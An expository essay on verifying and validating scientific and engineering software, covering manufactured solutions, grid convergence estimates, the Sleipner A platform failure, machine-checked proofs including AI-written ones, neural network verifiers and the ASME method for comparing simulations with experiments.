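The method suits opaque programs because nobody has to read the code. Roache and Steinberg first used it on about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that another program had written, and Roache thinks that checking those lines by eye would have been impossible. A person can follow the calculus for Burgers' equation in a few minutes, but the source term for the full equations of fluid flow is so long that testers leave the algebra to software. That software needs checking too, which brings back some of the regress that worried Durán and Formanek. Roache reports that in one study the algebra software wrote its constants with too few digits and spoiled the first round of tests.

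### Mistakes planted on purpose

Salari and Knupp describe a blind test of the method in a Sandia report, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Salari had written and verified a full flow solver with many options. Knupp deliberately put mistakes into copies of it, and Salari then tested them without knowing what Knupp had changed.

Roache reports 21 cases, including one placebo in which Knupp had changed nothing. Salari caught all ten of the planted mistakes that would have made the answers less accurate, along with several less serious ones. Several others, which Roache calls formal mistakes, did not change the order of accuracy, so they went undetected, as Knupp and Salari had expected.

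Catching ten out of ten is impressive but not conclusive, because a method that caught only 74% of such mistakes would still have about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. Knupp also chose the mistakes, and they may not resemble the ones that programmers make by accident. The mistakes found at Sandia are useful extra evidence because nobody planted them. Roache mentions another accidental case, in which a researcher testing a radiation program found mistakes in how it read its input and handled some boundary data.

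Some mistakes are beyond the method's reach:

- Mistakes that affect speed but not the answer. A faulty routine may take twice as many iterations to arrive at the correct result.
- Mistakes in terms that the chosen solution does not exercise. If U is a function of x plus a function of y, any term that depends on how x and y interact is zero, and the program can get it wrong with no effect.
- Mistakes in options that nobody switched on during the test.
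- Poor approximations that have nothing to do with cell size, such as placing the outer edge of the simulated region too close to a wing.

Within those limits, the method can be almost too sensitive. Roache says a cruder formula at a single boundary point can lower the observed order of the entire solution, even if it hardly changes the size of the error.

A more practical objection is the work involved. William Rider, a reviewer whom Roache quotes, says that source terms are difficult to produce and prone to error. Roache accepts that the method takes work but thinks the older approach takes more. For a program with 100 combinations of options, using one manufactured solution per combination instead of ten simplified textbook problems could cut the number of grid studies from 1,000 to 100. Evidently, not all developers are persuaded. According to Roache, Roy revisited the matter in 2015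 and concluded that users should generally not assume that a commercial, open-source or government program has passed code verification.

Roache argues that these tests are necessary even when a program's results match experiment well. If the program contains an unknown mistake, the experiment has validated the model plus the mistake, and another team that programs the same model correctly will get different results. Roache says that different flow programs have given different answers with what was supposedly the same turbulence model, partly because of coding errors and partly because of incomplete documentation.

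### Estimating the error in one result

A program that passes these tests can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid. Solution verification estimates that error without a known answer, usually by running the same problem on several grids and estimating the value the results approach as the grid gets finer.

The technique is called Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it to improve hand calculations of the stresses in a masonry dam. It assumes that each result f equals the limiting value f<sub>0</sub> plus an error of g × h<sup>p</sup>, where g is another constant. Three grids give three equations, which are enough to find f<sub>0</sub>, g and p.

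The NPARC Alliance tutorial on NASA's website applies this to the pressure recovery of an inlet for supersonic flow. On the finest grid the computed value was 0.97050. With cells twice as wide it was 0.96854, and with cells four times as wide it was 0.96178. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The two coarser grids differ by 0.00676 and the two finer ones by 0.00196. The first difference is 3.449 times the second, so the observed order is ln 3.449 ÷ ln 2 = 1.786.
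2. The limiting value is the finest result plus the last difference divided by (2<sup>1.786</sup> − 1), which is 0.97050 + 0.00196 ÷ 2.449 = 0.97130.
3. The grid convergence index turns the estimated error into a margin. It divides the last difference by the finest result and by 2.449, and then multiplies by a safety factor, here 1.25. This gives 0.103%, or about 0.001.

Roache proposed the index in 1994 because engineers often reported only the difference between their last two grids, which can badly mislead. In Roy's example, two results differ by 5%. The finer result is probably off by about 0.7% if the method is third-order and the cells are half as wide, but by about 9% if the method is first-order and the cells are only one and a half times finer.

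The safety factor is needed because the true limit is as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated value as short of it. Without it, Roy says, the margin would contain the true answer only about half the time. Roache recommends a factor of 1.25 when engineers have used three grids and the observed order matches the theoretical one, and 3 when they have used only two grids and must assume the order. In the NASA example the theoretical order was 2, so the observed order was fairly close but not an exact match. The tutorial attributes the difference to causes such as stretched cells, shocks and the turbulence model. A cautious engineer who used 3 anyway would get a margin of about 0.25%. Roy cites two studies that checked the index against larger sets of grids, one with at least sixteen for each problem. Both found that 1.25 worked well, though the larger study found this on its finer grids.

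The tutorial's final check is weak evidence that the grids are fine enough for the method to work. It divides the index for the coarser pair of grids by 3.449 times the index for the finer pair and gets 1.002, which the tutorial takes as confirmation. But this ratio simplifies to the finest result divided by the middle one, 0.97050 ÷ 0.96854, so it would be close to 1 for any two similar results, even if the assumptions had failed badly. Three results always fit three unknowns exactly, so a real test would need a fourth grid, or an observed order close to the theoretical one.

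### Coarse grids and shocks

Extrapolation works only in the asymptotic range, where the cells are so small that a single term dominates the error. Outside that range, Roy warns, the estimate may be close to random, and no safety factor is sure to be large enough. At the serpentine inlet's highest air speed, for example, only the two finest grids showed the flow separation on the bottom wall, so extrapolating from the three coarsest would have missed it.

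Richardson's formula is invalid at a shock because it assumes a smooth solution, and pressure there jumps almost instantly. Methods that are second-order elsewhere typically become first-order at a shock, and this mixture can make results rise on one grid and fall on the next. Calculating the observed order would then require the logarithm of a negative number. The NPARC Alliance still considers extrapolation usable for quantities that depend on the whole flow, such as pressure recovery. That seems reasonable if the observed order is steady across several grids, though it is a judgement rather than a proven result.

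Extrapolation also magnifies other numerical errors. Many solvers reach their answer by repeated correction, and users often stop them early to save time. Roy advises keeping the errors from stopping early and from rounding each at least 100 times smaller than the grid error.

A proper grid-refinement study often requires too much computation. Halving the width of every cell in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the solver usually has to take twice as many time steps, so the run needs about sixteen times as much computation. For the serpentine inlet, one more halving would produce 24 billion cells.

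### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, which kept it afloat. Engineers were lowering it into the water so that they could float the deck over it. About five metres short of the planned depth, a wall cracked open and water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. As the base sank, the cells imploded. Nobody was injured, according to NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation. The structure had cost $180 million, and the total loss came to about $700 million.

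In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) trace the failure to the walls of the tricells, small triangular spaces between neighbouring cells that were open at the top and filled with water. The water pushed these walls outwards. The designers had calculated the forces with finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces much as a flow solver divides a duct into cells. They seriously underestimated the shear at the ends of the walls, which is the force pushing one part of a wall sideways past the next. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts the underestimate at 47%, so the real shear was almost 1.9 times the calculated one.

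SINTEF traces the error to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell in NASTRAN, a widely used program. This makes Sleipner A a failure of solution verification. As far as anyone has shown, NASTRAN correctly solved the problem the designers gave it, but they had represented the tricell too crudely. If they had repeated the analysis with smaller elements around the tricell, the calculated shear would probably have changed enough for them to notice.

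It is less certain that this would have saved the platform, because there was a second error. Collins and colleagues say that the design rules overestimated how much shear the wall could withstand. The rules predicted that it would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. To survive 70 metres safely, the wall needed a calculated strength of 105 metres. If the figure of 120 already assumes the correct shear, the wall would have passed the design check even with a perfect grid. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also attributes the failure to two simultaneous errors, the second being how the designers arranged the steel reinforcement. The wall had no stirrups, the small steel bars that resist shear, at the height where it broke. Collins and colleagues calculated that extending the stirrups higher would have let the wall bear about 20 more metres of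 water.

The evidence for this explanation is good. Collins and colleagues' computer model predicted failure at 62 metres, though they already knew the answer. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) recounts that the builder, Norwegian Contractors, ran a separate inquiry and tested eight full-scale sections of the structure, which confirmed the causes.

The designers' programs checked several thousand places under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. But because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high, the programs did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls. The choice of what to check by hand therefore depended on the same numbers that the checks were supposed to test. The expensive formal quality assurance did not catch the problem either. The engineers went back to slide-rule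 methods for the replacement and had built most of it before the new computer results were ready.

### How many mistakes scientific programs contain

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports two large studies from the early 1990s of the quality of scientific software in regular use. In the first, an analysis tool searched programs for misuses of the programming language without running them. It covered 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C from dozens of fields. Fortran had about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines. For C, the paper gives about 5 in one place and 8 in another. Programs for safety-critical uses were no better than the rest. One nuclear engineering program did so badly that Hatton likened it to a random number generator.

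A fault of this kind may never affect a result, for instance if the program never runs the faulty line, so the second study looked at outputs. Oil companies search for oil by sending sound waves into the seabed and processing the echoes, and competing companies had each written their own software to do this from the same published mathematics. Hatton and a colleague, Andy Roberts, gave nine of these packages the same data and settings and compared the results after each of 14 processing steps. The packages agreed to about six significant figures after the first step, which only read in the data, but to only one by the end. Geologists needed two or three to interpret the results, and Hatton warned that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

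Hatton had good reasons to blame mistakes in the code. Results from one package run on different machines agreed to four figures, so hardware could not explain most of the loss. When the researchers reported discrepancies to the developers, the developers found a fault every time, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. But the researchers followed up only some of the discrepancies. The raw data also contained about as much noise as signal, which may have magnified small, legitimate differences between programs. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), Hatton and Roberts found that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

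Later figures on error rates are rougher but no more comforting. Techdirt's *Frequent Errors In Scientific Software May Undermine Many Published Results* quotes the biologist David Soergel, who cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Soergel points out that this estimate is for professional programmers, whereas graduate students write most programs for scientific data analysis.

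Defect counts do not measure how often the results are wrong. Hatton says in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that researchers have put much more effort into counting defects than into the harder problem of measuring their effect on output. The seismic study is therefore still valuable, even though its software is more than thirty years old and came from a single industry.

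### Why nobody can test every path

Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that more testing could not find every mistake in a large program, because there are too many possible paths through the code. They estimate that typical software has one yes-or-no branch in every ten lines, so even a 1,000-line program has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible paths. Testing them all at one per second would take about ten trillion times the age of the universe.

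Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path through a program at about 300 lines. A program of that length has 2<sup>30</sup> paths, which is about a billion rather than the hundred million they give, but the error hardly matters. Faster tests don't help much, because every ten extra lines double the number of paths, and many scientific programs have more than 100,000 lines.

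They also consider several remedies. Automated testing needs a test program, which may also contain mistakes. Error-checking code adds branches, and therefore more paths to test. Checking a program against a well-understood mathematical model works only if the program matches the model, and showing this can take as long as testing every path. The best remedy they mention is to keep critical programs simple, as pacemaker manufacturers have usually done.

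They conclude from this that nobody can know how errors are distributed in a large program, and that people can rely on it only under the conditions they have tested. The first claim is true if it means that testing cannot rule out a mistake on an untried path. They also argue that statistical sampling fails, because the sample would have to grow exponentially with the number of paths. But that is not so when engineers want to know how often the program fails in use, which is their usual question. A tester who draws cases at random from realistic use can estimate the failure rate without knowing how many paths there are, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country. Recognising a failure is difficult, however, because nobody knows the right answer for most simulations.

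Hatton measured agreement among nine packages in one industry, but Symons and Horner also cite him as showing that about 15 randomly chosen programs from diverse fields were accurate to at most one significant figure. His measurement does not support a claim about scientific software in general.

Roache takes almost the opposite view of testing. He holds that code verification is finished, like the proof of a theorem, once a program has shown the right order of accuracy on a solution that exercises every term. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Roache's claim covers one set of options at a time. A flow solver runs the same few formulas in billions of cells, so a mistake in one of them affects the whole solution and a grid study will probably reveal it. But a mistake that appears only when someone combines two rarely used options, or when a pressure crosses some threshold,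 could survive any number of grid studies. Engineers should therefore test the combination of options they intend to use. To cover every path at once, they would need a formal proof about the program's source code.

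## Machine-checked proof of programs, theorems and neural networks

A proof can cover every path through a program because it is based on the program's text rather than on test runs. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time. To prove that it gives n(n + 1)/2, it is enough to show that the running total is k(k + 1)/2 after k additions. This is true at the start, when k and the total are both 0. If it is true after k additions, adding k + 1 makes the total (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula's value for k + 1. The program is therefore correct for every n, including values that are never tested.

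With ordinary 32-bit integers, however, the program would go wrong at n = 65,536. The total should be 2,147,516,416, but the largest such integer is 2,147,483,647. The proof is valid, but it assumes that integers have no upper limit.

### A long proof and a short checker

Formal verification means proving, in a precise logical language, that a program meets its specification. For real programs the proofs are far too long to write and check by hand, so people use a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. A person, a search program or a learned model can propose the steps. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel (about 400 lines in HOL Light), accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a fixed list of rules, so nobody has to know how the steps were found.

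This gives the regress that Durán and Formanek left open a fairly good place to stop. Nobody can survey a proof of a million lines, but a few experts can survey 400 lines of kernel. They still have to take some things on trust, which Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, call the trusted computing base:

- The specification. If it leaves something out, so does the guarantee.
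- The checker. A mistake in the kernel, or in the scripts that run it and report its verdict, could let a false theorem through.
- The compiler. Many proofs are about source code, and a compiler may translate correct source code into incorrect machine instructions.
- The hardware and operating system. The proof assumes that the processor, disk and network behave as its authors described them.

### Bugs in verified software

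Compilers are a good test of how much proof helps, because a few have proofs and most do not. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version's output differed from the others, its compiler probably had a bug. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

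*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts the C compiler CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Its developers had proved in Rocq that the core of the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in the front end, which reads the C code and works out its types. This part had no proof at the time. One of the bugs made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits.

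The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a blog post, quotes Yang and colleagues as reporting that about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 version. They had found bugs in the middle end, which rearranges code to make it faster, in every other compiler they tested, but none there in CompCert. This is strong evidence that the proof worked. It applies less directly to simulations, because Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, which is most of what a flow solver does.

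Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in three verified distributed systems, the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep copies of data on several servers and have to keep the copies consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. The team found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and running tests.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
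| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar applied an old update again if the network duplicated a packet |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar tested a condition that was always true |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the hardest part to get right, and the team had looked for mistakes there in particular. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. But nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, so the proofs did not make the systems dependable as a whole. One crash happened inside code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The proof did not cover memory, just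 as the proof about adding whole numbers did not cover the size of an integer.

The other specification bug is open to dispute. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against executing the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and had never meant to guarantee this protection. If so, the proof was fine, but anyone who assumed the usual guarantee without reading the specification would have been misled.

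Three prototypes are a small sample, and the team concentrated on the systems' own code, so it may have missed problems elsewhere. Still, the code and specifications that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, which is manageable to test, and the team's test kit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. Their proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). After about four years, a panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer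 calculations. The full proof was not published until 2006.

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the team finished it in 2014. The main argument reduces the conjecture to three claims that need heavy computation. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that a single 2 GHz processor can check this argument in about five hours, but that checking one of the three claims, a large set of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours.

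The referees were 99% certain of the original proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the formal proof leaves much less to doubt. The team used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, so someone has to confirm that a statement proved in one means the same in the other. Someone also has to read the final theorem and check that its definitions of spheres and density are the usual ones. Both checks are easy compared with refereeing the original proof.

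### Proofs from a learned model

The same check works when the steps come from a learned model whose reasoning nobody can follow. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, to solve problem 728 on an online list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a post by the formal-verification company Galois, mentions it among several Erdős problems that AI has helped to solve. The problem concerns when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The systems proved that this happens infinitely often with a + b larger than n by roughly any chosen multiple of log n, even if a and b must each be a sizeable fraction of n. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, and the kernel accepted it. Nobody can say which of GPT-5.2's weights produced the idea, but that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

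Erdős's wording was ambiguous, so the mathematicians who maintain the list still had to work out which question he meant. Lean can check that a proof answers one version of a question, but it can't determine whether that is the version people care about.

For some theorems, the statement is easy to check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Reading them at one line per second would take five months, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> if n is greater than 2.

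Statements about software are longer. The company Succinct used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, and its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full protocol, reviewers may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Both sources come from companies with a commercial interest in verification, but the work on problem 728 ran into the same difficulty.

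### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, most software projects did not use formal verification because writing proofs took too much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. The team turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude tried to prove that no input could make the test fail.

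EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have established this.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

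The proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But they cover only a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They also assume that the hardware works correctly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. So the proofs mostly don't cover the machine code that people run, though a bug fixed in the source code is fixed for everyone.

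Leip's own project, from the security groups Zellic and V12, covers a complete run of one x86 program with glibc. This is harder, partly because glibc contains heavily optimized code. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version they had to verify, compared with 14 for the RISC-V equivalent in a simpler C library. Their proof still assumes a particular processor and allows the program to crash while starting up.

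The library proofs also do not show that the libraries give correct answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would pass, unless the original fuzz test checked the decoded image.

Proving that a program gives correct answers requires a fuller specification, and engineers can test whether that specification matches reality. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on it and on the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The proved interpreter still disagreed with the standard one on roughly 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

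### Bounds on a neural network's output

A neural network's weights may mean nothing to a person, but a trained network is a fixed formula, so people can prove things about its output. They usually try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than some small amount ε. A proof has to cover every such change, not just the ones that have been tested.

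Verifiers do this by computing bounds on the outputs of one layer of the network, then using them to compute bounds for the next. Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron B outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The output, y, is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

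1. With simple intervals, A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that A and B cannot both be 1 at once.
2. With straight lines as bounds, A is never above (x + 1)/2 and B is never above (1 − x)/2. In the sum, x cancels out, so y is at most 1 and the property holds.
3. If the lines had been too loose, the verifier could have split the problem. When x is positive, B is 0 and y equals x. When x is negative, A is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1.

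α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, combines linear bounds like these with splitting. Enough splitting will give an answer for any network built from neurons like these, but if n neurons could each be on or off, there may be 2<sup>n</sup> cases. Testing every path through a program has the same problem.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 11 teams. Both years included some problem sets from earlier competitions. One uses small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Another uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. The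 largest learned models have trillions of weights, so verifiers are far from handling them.

Judging verifiers by the number of weights in the networks they can handle also overstates their ability. If ε is tiny, most neurons stay either on or off across all the allowed inputs, so the bounds remain tight even in a big network. A much smaller network with a larger ε can be harder to verify.

### Verifiers and rounded numbers

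Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. If a network's classification depended on whether this sum was above 0.5, a proof about the exact sum would not hold for the network as it runs, and the network might classify the same input differently on a chip that adds in a different order. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so its bounds can be slightly too tight if its developers have not allowed for this.

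The competition's organizers used to accept a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the property, even if it strayed slightly outside the limits of the problem, so one tool could get credit for disproving a property that another had correctly proved. In 2026 they required counterexamples to obey the limits exactly and ran each one through a fixed version of the software that computes the network's output. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that very close cases may still depend on the details of the computation.

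In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, which should discourage careless claims. But the organizers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. They can check a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. This gives weaker assurance than Lean or Rocq, where a small kernel checks each proof. In the competition, people have to trust the whole verifier, a large program that often runs on GPUs.

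### Why nobody can prove that an image shows a tumour

To prove that a network recognizes tumours, somebody would need a specification that defines, in terms of pixel values, which images show a tumour. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why developers train networks on labelled examples instead. For avoiding aircraft collisions, however, engineers can state some rules in terms of distance and speed. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network should not advise a turn.

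Even a perfect description of a scan's pixels might not be enough to tell whether a patient has cancer. Two patients can have nearly identical scans when only one of them has it, and doctors may need a biopsy to tell which.

Proving that a network is locally robust does not show that its answers are correct. A network that answers "no tumour" to every scan is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove this almost instantly. If a network misreads a scan, a proof of robustness shows only that it also misreads all very similar scans. A hospital has to compare the network's answers with biopsy results to find out how often they are right.

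## Comparing a model with experiments

Engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with an experiment and trying to work out how much of the gap between the two results comes from equations that describe the physical system badly. The gap may also come from errors in the measurement, or in the air speeds, temperatures and material properties that they feed into the simulation. This makes their job harder than that of a hospital with biopsy results, which can count how many scans its network got right.

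### Experiments designed to test a model

Scientists usually run experiments to understand a physical process, to build a model of it, or to test whether hardware works. In *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2000) argue that a validation experiment differs from these because it is meant to measure how accurate a model's predictions are.

The choice of wind tunnel depends on whether the experiment is meant to test an aircraft or validate a model. Aircraft tests near the speed of sound often use perforated walls because they disturb the air less than solid walls do. But nobody can describe the flow through the holes accurately enough to simulate it. Solid walls are better for validation because an analyst can include them in the simulation.

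The experimenters also have to measure everything the simulation needs as input, such as the test model's actual dimensions, which may differ from the design, and the evenness of the incoming air. According to Oberkampf and Trucano, missing details like these are the most common reason published experiments are of little use for validation. They also want modellers and experimenters to plan the experiment together but get their results separately. The modellers should be told the test conditions, but should see the measurements only after handing in their own results.

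What a comparison shows also depends on which quantity the experimenters measure. A simulation can get the total force on a wing right and still be badly wrong about the heating, because the force adds up pressures over the whole surface, so local errors partly cancel. For a triangular wing at a low angle, Oberkampf and Trucano estimate that calculating the heat flowing into each part of the surface as accurately as the total force would take 100 to 1,000 times as many grid points.

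### The comparison error and its uncertainty

Engineers who simulate fluid flow and heat transfer can use a method from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), set out in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009). It starts with the comparison error, E = S − D, where S is the simulation's result and D is the measured value. This difference combines four errors:

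E = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

The model error is what engineers want to know. It is the error that would remain if they could solve the equations perfectly with perfect inputs. They do not know the other three errors, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. Grid refinement gives the numerical uncertainty, u<sub>num</sub>. Rerunning the simulation with slightly different inputs gives the input uncertainty, u<sub>input</sub>. The instruments and repeated measurements give the measurement uncertainty, u<sub>D</sub>. If the three errors are independent, their combined standard uncertainty is:

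u<sub>val</sub> = √(u<sub>num</sub>² + u<sub>input</sub>² + u<sub>D</sub>²)

Suppose a simulation predicts that a small heat exchanger transfers 102 watts, and an experiment measures 100. The numerical uncertainty is 0.5 watts, and the input and measurement uncertainties are 1 watt each.

1. The comparison error is 102 − 100 = 2 watts.
2. The combined uncertainty is √(0.25 + 1 + 1) = √2.25 = 1.5 watts.
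3. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the model error is within twice this uncertainty of E, which means between −1 and 5 watts.

This range includes zero, but that does not show that the model agrees with the experiment, because the model could also be 5 watts too high. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the method estimates the model error and is not a pass/fail test. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 6 watts can use this model under the tested conditions, but one who can tolerate only 3 watts cannot yet tell whether it is good enough.

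The formula gives the wrong answer if the errors are not independent. For example, the engineers might use one faulty thermometer both to set the simulation's inlet temperature and to measure the outlet temperature. The two errors would partly cancel in E, so adding their squares would overstate the uncertainty.

### Why a noisy experiment shows so little

If the measurement uncertainty is 10 watts instead of 1, the combined uncertainty rises to about 10.1 watts. The table shows the likely range of the model error for this simulation and for a much worse one that predicts 115 watts.

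| Simulation's result | Careful experiment (u<sub>D</sub> = 1) | Noisy experiment (u<sub>D</sub> = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 102 watts | −1 to 5 | −18 to 22 |
| 115 watts | 12 to 18 | −5 to 35 |

The careful experiment shows which model is worse, but in the noisy one both ranges include zero, so both models count as agreeing with the data. Oberkampf and Trucano criticized an earlier method by Hugh Coleman and Fred Stern for this reason. That method declared a result validated if the comparison error was smaller than the combined uncertainty, so a team could pass by increasing the uncertainty with a worse experiment or a coarser grid.

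The National Research Council points out that a statistical test of whether a model's error is exactly zero cannot reject even an extremely biased model when the data are very uncertain, but will reject a very useful one when there is a great deal of precise data, because the model's error is never exactly zero. It is better to estimate a range for the error and compare the whole range with a tolerance chosen beforehand.

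*Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) compares the simulated spread of a jet with measurements. The error in the density-based spreading rate was 0.024 and the uncertainty was 0.018, so the model error was probably between 0.006 and 0.042. The acceptable limit was 0.004, so the model failed even at the low end of this range. The uncertainty estimate was rough, because it came mostly from scatter in the simulation's own results and the researchers assumed a value of 2% for two of its components.

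Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. The average of 25 measurements, each uncertain by 10 watts, is uncertain by only 2 watts. But averaging does not reduce a bias that affects every measurement in the same way, and experimenters are not good at estimating their own biases. Oberkampf and Trucano cite a study of 15 measurements of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, made between 1895 and 1961. Each new value fell outside the previous experimenter's uncertainty range. In their own work on high-speed wind tunnels, a bias from uneven airflow made up as much as 90% of the total uncertainty. If u<sub>D</sub> leaves out a bias like this, engineers may mistake the effect of a fault in the wind tunnel for an error in the model.

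### From components to whole systems

Engineers can rarely do a good validation experiment on a whole aircraft or power station. Oberkampf and Trucano therefore recommend testing a model in tiers, and work through the example of a hypersonic cruise missile:

- Unit problems involve one kind of physics and a simple shape, such as smooth high-speed flow over a cone.
- Benchmark cases combine two or three kinds of physics in specially made hardware. An example is turbulent flow over a surface that is burning away.
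- Subsystem cases use real parts, such as the missile's heat shield together with the metal skin and structure beneath it.
- The complete system is the missile itself under realistic conditions.

Tests closer to the complete system give more relevant evidence, but that evidence tends to be lower in quality. In a university laboratory, researchers can measure nearly every input to a unit problem. In a test of the complete missile, many inputs go unmeasured, and the experimental uncertainty is usually not analyzed. Some systems are impossible to test, such as the containment building of a nuclear power station during a catastrophic failure. Nuclear engineers also work in tiers and call the lowest one "separate effects testing" (*CFD Validation Experiments*).

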